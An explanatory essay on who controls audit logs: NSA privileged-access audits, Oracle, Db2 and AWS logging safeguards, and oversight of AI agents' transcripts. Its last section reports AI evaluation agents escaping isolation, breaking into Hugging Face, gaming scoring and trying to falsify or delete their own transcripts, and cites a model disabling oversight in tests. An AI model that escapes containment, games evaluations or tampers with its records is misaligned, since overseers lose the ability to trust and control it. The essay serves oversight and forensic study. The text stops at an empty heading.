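The NSA called its post-Snowden programme Secure-the-Net and divided it into 40 initiatives. Alexander's successor wanted them all finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress then asked the Defense Department's Inspector General to check.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), report number DODIG-2016-129, covers seven initiatives on privileged access that the auditors considered especially important. The report was secret until June 2017, when the government released a redacted version in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017).

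| Initiative | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Introduce a new system administration model, with access in tiers according to people's tasks | Effectively implemented |
| Count system administrators and remove privileged access from users who do not need it | Effectively implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for system administrators | Partly implemented |
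| Use technology to oversee privileged users' activities | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents, who may move data with removable media | Not effectively implemented |

Two-stage authentication requires a person to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a physical token, which makes a borrowed password much less useful. Unlike a two-person rule, it doesn't involve a second person. The NSA had not extended it to all its high-risk administrators and had no formal process for choosing who should get it first.

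Two-person access to the rooms was also incomplete. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Someone who entered with a colleague could therefore reach equipment that neither had come to service. The four sites, none of them in Hawaii, were not a statistical sample, so the finding does not show how common unlocked racks were across the agency.

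### Counting the privileged users

The Department of Defense Inspector General found that, before the programme began, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the count in a manual spreadsheet, which they no longer had. Alexander's figure of 1,000 may still have been about right, because it covered only system administrators, and other users could also have privileged access.

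In the summer of 2013 the agency removed privileged access from some users and made them reapply with a justification. It recorded its initiative to reduce the number of privileged users as complete that July, although people were still reapplying in September. The auditors repeatedly asked for documents showing how many privileged users there were before and after the initiative, but officials could not supply them. The agency reported the new total as a reduction, but the auditors thought it should have been the starting point for one. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

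Much the same happened with the data transfer agents. The NSA's manual list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency made all the agents reapply, then claimed to have reduced their number by comparing the number of applications with an estimate it could not support. The number of agents grew over the next 12 months. The deputy chief information officer said the actual aim had been to overhaul how the agency vetted them.

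Making people reapply has some value even if the total does not fall, because managers must reconsider who needs access and the agency gets a list of those who have it. An audit administrator needs that list to know whose actions to watch. But the agency could not document the large cut that Alexander had promised.

### Monitoring, and what the redactions hide

The initiative to oversee privileged users with technology came closest to providing a separate audit trail. The auditors found that the agency had not fully implemented it. They recommended a plan with milestones for automating the monitoring of all system and network administrators.

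Most of the detail is redacted, including what the monitoring technology did, which users it covered and what it missed. The public therefore cannot tell who held the monitoring records, whether an administrator could stop the monitoring or delete the results, or how well the NSA separated audit administration from system administration for the users it monitored.

The redactions also remove the numbers of administrators, privileged users and transfer agents, so readers know that the totals rose but not by how much. They hide much of the description of the administrator tiers, most details of two-stage authentication and most of the list of 40 initiatives. The codes beside the redactions cite the rules on classified information and a law that lets the NSA withhold facts about its activities and staff. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a description of unmonitored administrators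 would be useful to a spy, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the NSA repaired its controls.

### The agency's reply

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, agreed with all the recommendations. He called the agency's progress "a good news story". He argued that no single measure can eliminate the threat from insiders, but that several layers of defence had together significantly reduced the risk.

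He objected to the auditors' statement that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning for them, and preferred wording such as "sense of urgency". The auditors accepted that the agency had been reacting to an emergency, but kept the statement. They blamed the incomplete work on the lack of a strategy, and found that officials had sometimes declared an initiative complete before writing the internal report on it.

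The auditors found some of his commitments inadequate. His plan for two-stage authentication left out some system and network administrators, and he had not committed to monitoring everyone with privileged access. They asked him to respond again by 27 September 2016. The House committee reported that four of the initiatives were still unfinished in August 2016, and that Congress had told the agency to produce a plan for finishing its security improvements by the end of 2018.

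### Later findings

The NSA's inspector general issued its first unclassified summary of audits in July 2018. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the summary listed two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms among the controls the agency had not properly implemented. The agency had 699 open recommendations at the end of March 2018, and 76% of them were overdue, although many probably had nothing to do with computer security.

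The same finding appeared in the inspector general's report for October 2018 to March 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019). Burgess, a former CIA officer, described it again in an account of a later report, which also criticised the agency for not acting on earlier recommendations about removable media. The wording barely changed between reports, so the repeats may reflect an old recommendation that was still open rather than new failures. Even so, the agency had announced the rule in 2013, and more than five years later its inspector general was still reporting that it had not properly applied the rule to its server rooms.

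## Keeping the log outside the administrator's system: databases and cloud accounts

After 2013 the NSA tried to restrain its administrators mostly with approvals, monitoring and reviews of who needed access. Database and cloud vendors have put more work into moving the audit trail away from administrators, to a protected part of the same database, another server or a separate cloud account.

A database is software that stores information in tables and answers requests to read or change it. A database administrator (DBA) creates the tables and user accounts, tunes the software and makes backups. Databases have their own audit trails because the operating system can record only that a few large files changed, not which employee looked up which salary. The operating system has its own administrator, so a database's audit trail needs protection from that person as well as from the DBA.

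### Audit tables that DBAs could edit

Oracle Database 11g still wrote audit records to tables owned by SYS, its most powerful account. A DBA working as SYS could delete a single incriminating row and leave the rest.

In 2007 Peter Dixon asked a mailing list how to stop DBAs from changing or deleting these records at his site. The reply, archived by Oracle FAQ (2007), quoted Oracle's description of a new feature in version 10g. Oracle acknowledged that a DBA could also alter or delete audit files in the operating system, and to reduce that risk it now let the database send records to syslog, the standard Unix logging service, which can forward them to another machine. This may not have helped Dixon, whose site had already ruled out sending the records to an operating system log.

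### Oracle's protected audit trail

Oracle introduced unified auditing in version 12c. Oracle's *Introduction to Auditing* describes an audit table that accepts only new records and belongs to an internal account, AUDSYS, which nobody can log in to. If someone tries to edit or empty the table directly, the database blocks the change and records the attempt. According to *Provisioning Audit Policies*, the database always audits such attempts and what administrators do while it is shut down.

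*The Security of AUDSYS and AUDSYS.AUD$UNIFIED* describes how Finnigan, an independent consultant, tried to get past these protections with administrator rights. He unlocked the internal account and gave it a password, but the database still rejected the login and blocked him from deleting records from the table. An authorised user can still purge records in bulk, such as all those older than a chosen date, but can no longer delete individual records. This is an improvement because a reviewer is much more likely to notice that a month of records is missing than that one record is.

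Oracle divides the remaining powers between two roles. The audit administrator chooses what the database records, and reads and purges the trail. The audit viewer can only read and analyse the trail, which suits an external auditor. Oracle recommends giving these roles to dedicated security staff instead of DBAs. But SYS has both roles by default, so a DBA who can log in as SYS can also act as audit administrator, the same flaw as in Red Hat's merged roles.

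Finnigan also found a less obvious weakness in July 2025. In versions 12c to 21c, unified auditing by default runs alongside the older audit system. When he turned off the older system on a test database, unified auditing stopped recording too. He then purged the trail and created a user account, and neither action left a record, although a purge is supposed to leave one. This was one person's test of one database, and Oracle's current documentation says that unified auditing does not depend on the older system's settings. Oracle has also ended support for the older system in its latest version, 26ai. Even so, vendors' documentation is evidence of how they designed a control, and a site has to test whether its own installation works that way.

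### Restricting SYS

Taking audit powers away from SYS requires Database Vault, an additional Oracle product. It gives account management and security administration to separate roles, so SYS can no longer create users. In version 26ai, it also blocks SYS and people with the audit roles from accessing the audit trail unless they have a separate authorisation. In Oracle's *Creating Unified Audit Policies and Accessing Audit Records*, one account grants a person the audit administrator role, and the Database Vault owner's account authorises them to use it.

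This is a better defence against role dominance than Gligor's 1989 scheme, in which one administrator could apparently take over the Auditor's account by resetting its password. It may still be incomplete. Database Vault's account manager can reset passwords, so a site should check whether that includes the audit administrator's. The same person can also hold several of the accounts. Oracle says in its security guidelines that auditors look for separate accounts for different responsibilities, and that the number of people assigned to the work is "less important".

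Database Vault can be hard to deploy and keep enabled. An engineer writing for Oracle A-Team, a blog by Oracle specialists, describes customers whose scripts and monitoring tools all relied on SYS having unrestricted privileges. When they enabled Database Vault, automation that had worked for years stopped working. The engineer has "many times" seen organisations either never deploy the product or deploy it badly and later quietly disable it. This is one engineer's experience rather than a measured rate, but vendors' employees rarely have a reason to exaggerate how often customers give up on a product.

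The engineer advises first giving the Database Vault roles back to SYS, which Oracle supports, and then removing them once the DBAs have changed how they work. In tests on version 19c, SYS still could not directly read data that Database Vault protected, even with all three main roles. But one of those roles lets SYS switch the protection off, so SYS can cancel the separation of duty for as long as it holds that role. The engineer therefore considers it essential during this period to copy audit records to a central store and to alert the security team whenever anyone changes the protection.

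### The machine under the database

Oracle says Database Vault does not protect against someone with root access or the operating system account that owns the Oracle software. Root can also log in as that account. Encryption can prevent root from reading the database's files but not from deleting them.

Root also has an opportunity to tamper with the log more selectively. When the database is closed or read-only, it cannot add to its protected audit table, so it writes audit records to ordinary operating system files. Until those records are moved somewhere safer, root can presumably delete them without touching the table. Databases are closed during maintenance, when administrators do some of their most powerful work.

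Oracle recommends locking away the passwords for these accounts and releasing them only for particular tasks. It also suggests auditing the accounts more closely while someone is using them, even recording keystrokes and video. These recordings would be useful evidence, as long as root on the same machine cannot delete them.

### Db2's security administrator

IBM's Db2 database divides administration among three administrators. IBM's *Security administration authority (SECADM)* dates the clear separation of their duties to version 9.7. The security administrator decides what a database audits and is the only person who can appoint its database administrators or other security administrators, but cannot read the data in users' tables. IBM's *Database administration authority (DBADM)* explains that the database administrator can run almost all of Db2's built-in routines, but not the audit routines.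 The database administrator also cannot grant himself the missing authority, so he does not dominate the security administrator inside the database.

The separation takes effect only if the organisation assigns the two authorities to different people. According to IBM's *Default privileges granted on creating a database*, whoever creates a database receives both. Unless someone reassigns one of them, the same person administers the database and decides what it audits.

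The system administrator, who runs the whole Db2 installation, also has considerable power over the logs. According to IBM's *Introduction to the Db2 audit facility*, this administrator controls auditing for the whole installation and can archive the logs of individual databases. According to IBM's *db2audit*, the installation's owner can read and write the log files, and ordinary file commands can delete them once they are archived. The system administrator also chooses the directory for every database's log. The people who run the system therefore hold the logs, even though the security administrator controls what goes into them.

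The operating system's administrator may be able to become a Db2 system administrator. Tenable's *DISA STIG IBM DB2 v10.5 LUW v2r1 Database.audit*, a copy of a US defence checklist, notes that Db2's system administrators are members of a group that the platform manages outside the database. Someone who can change that group can add himself to it.

On mainframes, IBM uses the same dependence on outside software to strengthen auditing. IBM's *Db2 audit policies* describes a "secure" policy that only the security administrator can stop, and a "tamper-proof" one that nobody can change or stop with Db2 authority alone. Changing or stopping the tamper-proof policy also requires authorisation in RACF, IBM's separate access-control software for mainframes, according to IBM's *Creating and activating audit policies*. If different people run Db2 and RACF, no Db2 administrator can reduce what that policy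 records without help. Both policies protect the recording process, so a site still has to protect the finished records.

### A separate collection server

NIST requires high-impact systems to store audit records on a separate machine. Oracle Audit Vault and Database Firewall does this by collecting records from many databases on its own server. Neither the DBA nor the operating system's administrator needs an account on that server.

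Oracle separates administrators from auditors on that server too. Oracle explains that the administrator registers each database and enters its address and password, while an auditor sees only the databases that a "super auditor" has given him access to. Super auditors also create other auditors' accounts, according to Oracle's *Managing Access and Other Settings*. This keeps the server administrator from appointing auditors, which the medium-robustness profiles of 2007 failed to do. The server administrator can presumably still stop collection from a database by changing its registration, and anyone with root on the server can do more.

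A simpler method is to send a summary of each record to syslog, which unified auditing has supported since version 18c. Finnigan points out that if an attacker managed to alter the protected table, an investigator could compare what remained with the syslog copy. The copy contains only part of each record, because syslog limits the length of a line. It also has to be sent to another machine, because root can edit a local copy.

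### One trail for many cloud accounts

Companies that rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) usually have several accounts, each a separately administered collection of servers, storage and databases. A company may have one account for payroll and another for its website, and can group them into an organisation under a management account. The AWS service CloudTrail records requests such as those to create a server, change someone's permissions or delete a database.

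If each account runs its own trail, its administrator can switch the trail off, just as root can on a Linux server. An organisation trail covers all the accounts. AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization* says that users in the other accounts, called member accounts, can see this trail but cannot delete it, turn it off or change what it records. When the company adds an account, logging starts there automatically. Securosis, a cloud security training site, adds that the company can store the records in any other account, and that attackers who break into an account cannot disable the trail from inside it.

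Unlike DigiNotar's intruder, who controlled the servers that held the certificate logs, an intruder who captures a member account in this arrangement controls neither the trail nor the stored records. There are still ways for activity to go unrecorded, however:

- CloudTrail records requests to AWS, not what someone does inside a rented server. An administrator logged in there as root can edit local files without creating a CloudTrail record.
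- Reading a stored file counts as a "data event", which the trail includes only if the company chooses to record it.
- AWS divides its service into geographical regions, some of which customers have to enable. If a company bases its trail in one of these, a member account that has not enabled the region sends nothing to the trail.
- AWS creates the trail even if the permissions on the storage are wrong and it cannot deliver the records. The trail will then appear in every account while no records arrive.
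- If a member account leaves the organisation, the trail stops recording it, although the earlier records remain.

### Locking the settings and the records

Many companies store the records in a log archive account used for nothing else. People who investigate incidents need to read the records but not change them, so AWS's standard layout includes a separate account for audit work. According to a user's answer to *control tower organizational trail with delegated account* on AWS re:Post, programs in that account can read the archive through a read-only role.

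The management account can also set a service control policy, an upper limit on what anyone in a member account may do, including that account's root user. The policy can forbid stopping or altering any trail. This protects trails that member accounts create for themselves, which the organisation trail's built-in protection does not cover. Companies often also forbid member accounts from leaving the organisation, since an account that leaves is no longer logged by the organisation trail. But service control policies do not restrict the management account.

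AWS storage also has a retention lock called Object Lock. In its strict "compliance" mode, nobody, not even the account's root user, can delete or overwrite a file before a set date or make that date earlier. A weaker "governance" mode lets users with a special permission override the lock. Google and Microsoft offer similar locks. The strict mode gives a company more protection than a separate audit administrator who can delete records, because it does not depend on that person's honesty. However, the company cannot remove anything early, even personal data it should never have logged.

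### Three accounts

Suppose a company has three AWS accounts, each administered by a different person. The workload account holds the payroll files, the log archive account holds the audit records, and the management account owns the organisation trail. The company has turned on data events for the payroll files and locked the audit records in compliance mode for a year.

When the workload administrator opens a payroll file out of curiosity, CloudTrail records the access and usually delivers the record to the log archive account within several minutes. The table lists what each person could do about it.

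| Power | Workload administrator | Log administrator | Holder of the management account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the trail | No | No, but can block delivery to the archive | Yes |
| Narrow what the trail records | No | No | Yes |
| Read the stored records | No | Yes | Yes, after gaining access to the archive account |
| Delete a record within the year | No | No | Not singly, but can close the whole archive account |

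From inside his account, the workload administrator cannot hide the visit to the payroll file. The log administrator could help him by blocking delivery of the records beforehand, but other people could notice the gap, and the log administrator could do nothing about records that had already arrived.

The management account still dominates, in Gligor's terms, both the workload account and the log archive account. Its administrator can stop the trail, remove the workload account from the organisation or lift the policy that restricts the other accounts. He can usually also enter the log archive account, because AWS by default gives the management account an administrator role in each account it creates. He cannot break the storage lock on any file, but he can close the archive account, and AWS deletes the contents of a closed account after 90 days. The company can prevent the deletion if it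 notices the closure and reopens the account before then.

A company can reduce how often people need to use the management account by appointing up to three member accounts to manage the organisation's trails, as AWS's *Organization delegated administrator* describes. A delegated administrator can change or delete a trail but cannot appoint other delegates, and the management account still owns the trail. AWS's *Deleting a trail with the CloudTrail console* warns that if a delegate deletes an organisation's trail, it disappears from every member account.

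If the company makes the log archive account a delegate, that account's administrator becomes much like Gligor's Auditor, controlling both what the trail records and where the records go. This is less risky than it was in 1989 because the storage is locked, so the administrator could stop future recording but could not erase existing records. The company might still prefer to delegate to a third person, so that no one on its log staff can both stop the trail and block delivery.

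This separation does not help if one engineer administers all three accounts, as may well happen at small companies. The storage lock is then the main protection left, because it limits even the person who set it.

### Logs that customers cannot switch off

The large providers also keep a basic administrative log that customers cannot disable.

| Provider | Log that is always on | Kept for | Records the customer usually has to turn on |
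|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | CloudTrail event history | 90 days | Reads and changes of stored data |
| Google Cloud | Admin Activity audit logs | 400 days | Most reads of data |
| Microsoft Azure | Activity log | 90 days | Detailed logs of individual services |

These logs also cover the people at the top of the customer's organisation. If the holder of the management account stops the organisation trail, AWS's event history for that account records the request, and they cannot delete the entry. Someone else with permission to view that history has to check it within 90 days. AWS keeps a separate event history for each account, so a reviewer who can see only the workload account's history won't find the request.

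Google's longer period is useful because companies often discover break-ins months late. But all three logs mainly cover changes to settings and permissions. An administrator who reads a payroll file changes neither, so the always-on log may not record it. Customers can pay for more detailed records, but an administrator with enough authority can switch those off.

### The provider

The cloud provider runs the logging service, the storage lock and the software that keeps accounts separate. It is in the position of Gligor's System Programmer, whose code every other role depends on. Its staff are also subject to rules and logging, but the customer cannot inspect most of these controls. Google offers some customers a log of when its employees access their data, and Microsoft can ask a customer's permission before its engineers access that customer's data. Both controls are useful, but each provider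 still produces the evidence about its own employees, as Fujitsu did for Horizon.

The provider also decides which records customers can get. In 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at US government departments and other organisations. The State Department discovered the intrusion through a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft included only in its more expensive subscriptions at the time. Microsoft later gave more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge. It also said that, because of its log retention limits, it had no specific evidence of how the key had been taken.

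In September 2024, a fault in Microsoft's log-collection software lost some customers' security logs over more than two weeks. Customers could not have prevented the loss by separating their own administrators' roles.

Neither incident involved a provider's employee tampering with a customer's records. A provider also has far less reason to hide a payroll clerk's snooping than the clerk's employer might, and the customer's administrators have no authority over the provider's staff. The provider is therefore a good custodian of the records for disputes within the customer's company. In a dispute between the customer and the provider, the customer would need copies of the records somewhere the provider does not control.

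## AI agents: who controls the record of what the agent did

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that acts through tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a cloud account. The model only produces text. A program around it, often called a harness, gives it the task, then runs the commands the model writes and returns the results until the task is finished. As it runs, the harness usually writes a transcript of the instructions, the model's requests to use tools (tool calls), the results, and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before acting.

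Agents work with somebody's credentials. If a programmer starts a coding agent from her own account, the operating system treats them as the same user, and the agent can open, change or delete nearly anything she can unless she or her employer restricts it further. An agent with an administrator's credentials is a privileged user, and the transcript of its actions is another log that a privileged user may be able to access.

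Three parties have power over the record of an agent's work.

| Party | Can switch off | Can alter | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, with its user's credentials | Any recording that the user's account controls | Transcripts and logs that the account can write to | Its reasons, if they do not appear in its chain of thought |
| The deploying organisation's engineers | Local transcripts, exported records and gateway logs | Stored copies on machines they administer | The organisation's logs, from outsiders |
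| The developer that runs the model | Its own copy of the conversations | The model, its own copy and often the harness | The chain of thought, and how it trained the model |

### A transcript in the programmer's own files

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in her employer's payroll program. While looking for the cause, the agent opens a file of real salaries that it did not need. Her manager later wants to know whether the agent opened the file and whether she told it to.

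Claude Code writes its transcripts to her home directory as plain text. They contain whatever passes through a tool, including file contents and command output, so an intact transcript would probably answer both questions. But according to Anthropic's documentation, only the operating system's file permissions protect the transcripts. Those permissions keep out her colleagues, but not her or the programs she runs. Whether they keep out the agent depends on how she has restricted it.

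By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. The user can shorten this to one day, stop it from writing transcripts, or delete the existing ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also keeps its records with the user. It stores its local state in the user's home directory, with a history file if history is enabled (OpenAI, *Advanced Configuration*). *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure* (lin-guanguo, 2025), a set of notes on the file layout, reports that session conversations are stored there too.

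Her employer can make some of these choices for her. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes settings that a company deploys to every programmer's machine and that override the programmer's own. For example, the company can fix how long Claude Code keeps transcripts before deleting them, but she can still delete the transcript by hand.

The policy may also be a file on her own computer, where someone with administrator rights could presumably change it. Claude Code can instead fetch it from Anthropic's servers or from a gateway the company runs. However, sessions in Cowork, another agent in Anthropic's desktop app, do not receive the policy from Anthropic's servers.

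### A gateway that another team runs

The company next has Claude Code report its tool calls through a gateway to a log server. The security team runs both machines, and the programmer and her agent have no rights on either. Once a record arrives, they have no more access to it than a cloud administrator has to records in a separate log account.

Claude Code can export these records in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for monitoring data. A company can lock the destination so that a programmer cannot send the records to a different server. It has to separately lock the settings that turn each kind of record on or off, because otherwise a programmer's own settings can still stop the export. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a similar stream of events from Cowork into a company's security log system.

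The exported record contains less than the transcript. Claude Code can export traces that link each prompt to the actions that followed it, but by default it hides the prompt text, the details of what the agent asked a tool to do, and the content that came back. The security team may therefore learn that the agent read a file but not which one. Even with those details turned on, Claude Code records output from only some tools, records none from failed calls, and by default cuts output off at 60 KB.

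A company can also end up with no list of the agent's actions. According to Coralogix's instructions for connecting Claude Code to its monitoring service, a gateway forwards only metrics unless the company turns on logs. Metrics help the company work out costs, but the manager would not learn about the salary file from them.

Claude Code also reports only its own actions. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the export may include the command that started the script but not every file the script opened. The payroll server's own audit trail can record the missing file accesses, but it will probably list them under the programmer's name, because the agent used her account. Giving the agent its own account would let a reviewer distinguish its actions from hers.

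These records come from software on the programmer's machine, and anyone who can replace that software can change what it reports. A gateway gives stronger evidence when the agent has to go through it to reach a resource. If the salary file is on a server that accepts connections only from the gateway, the gateway can log each request whatever the agent's own software reports, although the gateway still can't record what the agent does locally.

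### The copy at the model provider

Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine, but the model runs on a provider's servers, so the provider receives her prompts and produces the model's replies. When the agent reads a file, Claude Code normally sends the contents to the provider too, because the model needs them to continue.

Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default, though some can arrange for it to keep none. It also keeps individual subscribers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

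Neither the programmer nor her employer's engineers can edit this copy. But it is a copy of a conversation, so it does not independently establish what happened on her machine. It may also be deleted before a manager asks for it, and under the standard terms six weeks is too late. If the programmer used the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's machines, she can also delete the session herself, which permanently removes its event data.

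The provider has little reason to take sides in a dispute between a programmer and her manager, but it is less neutral about whether its own model followed her instructions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models on its own machines, so it was both the deploying organisation and the model developer. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on isolation from the internet. The agents escaped that isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

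When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose agents were responsible or which model was behind them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. Many of the details came from the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a third party's computing environment and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own platform's logs.

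OpenAI made the connection after an alert on 19 July led its staff to unusual activity on its internal systems, according to its August 2026 technical report on the incident. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match between the two companies' findings is good evidence because neither company controlled the other's logs.

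OpenAI's records had contained warnings for weeks. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the agents could use. They took it offline and restricted access, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

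Separate log custody would not have fixed this, because staff had the records and read them. They lacked a clear rule for when to stop a test. An independent reviewer with no stake in finishing the evaluation might have called for a halt sooner, but only if the reviewer understood the alerts. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

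OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had concentrated on staff using coding agents, not on research runs like this one. The company is now extending it and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors, the staff who respond to alerts and the power to stop a run are all inside OpenAI.

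### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

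*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on two main sets of records, both supplied by OpenAI: a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought. The investigators could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

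At first they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set. To test its coverage, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the transcripts of agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because most transcripts were missing small pieces, they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

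This check was sensible because a missing transcript would leave a message without an author, but it would not catch an agent whose transcript and messages were both missing. The researchers also lacked exact times for individual actions and had to reconstruct them.

Hugging Face had inferred from its own evidence that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the chains of thought that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. A victim's logs can show which files an intruder took, but in this case the best evidence of the agents' purpose was in records that only OpenAI could supply. That evidence is limited too, because a chain of thought may leave out what influenced the model.

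OpenAI set the scope and chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

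OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 chain-of-thought excerpts verbatim, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They stand by their findings but admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

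A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, required by law if companies would not agree to it.

OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI (2026) said was helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done. According to the technical report, OpenAI retained such experts to assist its lawyers. This is common after a break-in, but it means CrowdStrike was working for the company whose conduct was in question.

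### Agents that tried to change their own records

Some of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. They were wrong about this, but many of them worked on ways to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false entries. The false entries they found were all small experiments and easy to spot. They found no case of an agent editing or deleting a transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out.

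There is a similar doubt about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have changed the board first. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and the deletion attempts the researchers saw had failed. If OpenAI had been sending the entries to a machine that the agents could not reach, the researchers could have compared the two copies.

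The agents acted to raise their score, not to escape human control, but a false entry misleads an investigator in either case.

Developers had seen related behaviour before. In December 2024, OpenAI published test results for its o1 model in a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. Some of the tests, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, were designed to give the model an opportunity to disable an oversight mechanism. It tried to do so about 5% of the time when strongly instructed to pursue a goal. In July 2026, agents worked on falsifying their records during an evaluation that was not designed to tempt them.

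The investigators faced another problem of independence. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that their analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They did not notice the analysis agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

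Hugging Face avoided this by accident. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. So a different developer's model did the analysis, although Hugging Face did not know at the time that this mattered.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess loan applications, and safety components of products such as medical devices. A coding agent that repairs a payroll program would not normally count as high-risk.

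| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

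Both retention periods must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set different periods. The duties for most listed uses, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

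None of the three articles requires anyone independent to hold the logs. A regulator can ask a provider for access to them, but the provider may have had sole custody until then. A deployer has to keep only the logs "under its control", so if they are all on the provider's servers, it may have nothing to keep and must rely on the provider to keep them.

Anthropic's products keep transcripts for 30 days by default, much less than six months, so a company that relied on those transcripts as its logs for a high-risk system would have to change the setting or export them. The Act would not have helped with the July intrusion, because it generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

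### Evaluators inside and auditors outside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment.

In the August investigation, the researchers arrived more than two weeks after the attack and had to learn how OpenAI's systems worked while they investigated. An embedded evaluator could avoid both problems, and might have seen the June alert. But working inside the company does not give an evaluator custody of the logs. The evaluator would resemble Gligor's Auditor only if they could also choose what to examine and had a copy of the records that the company's engineers could not delete.

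On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). As with Ernst & Young's warnings about Horizon, an external auditor's findings help only if the company acts on them, and because the accord is voluntary, the auditor has little power to make the company do so.

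### The case for outside custody, and its costs

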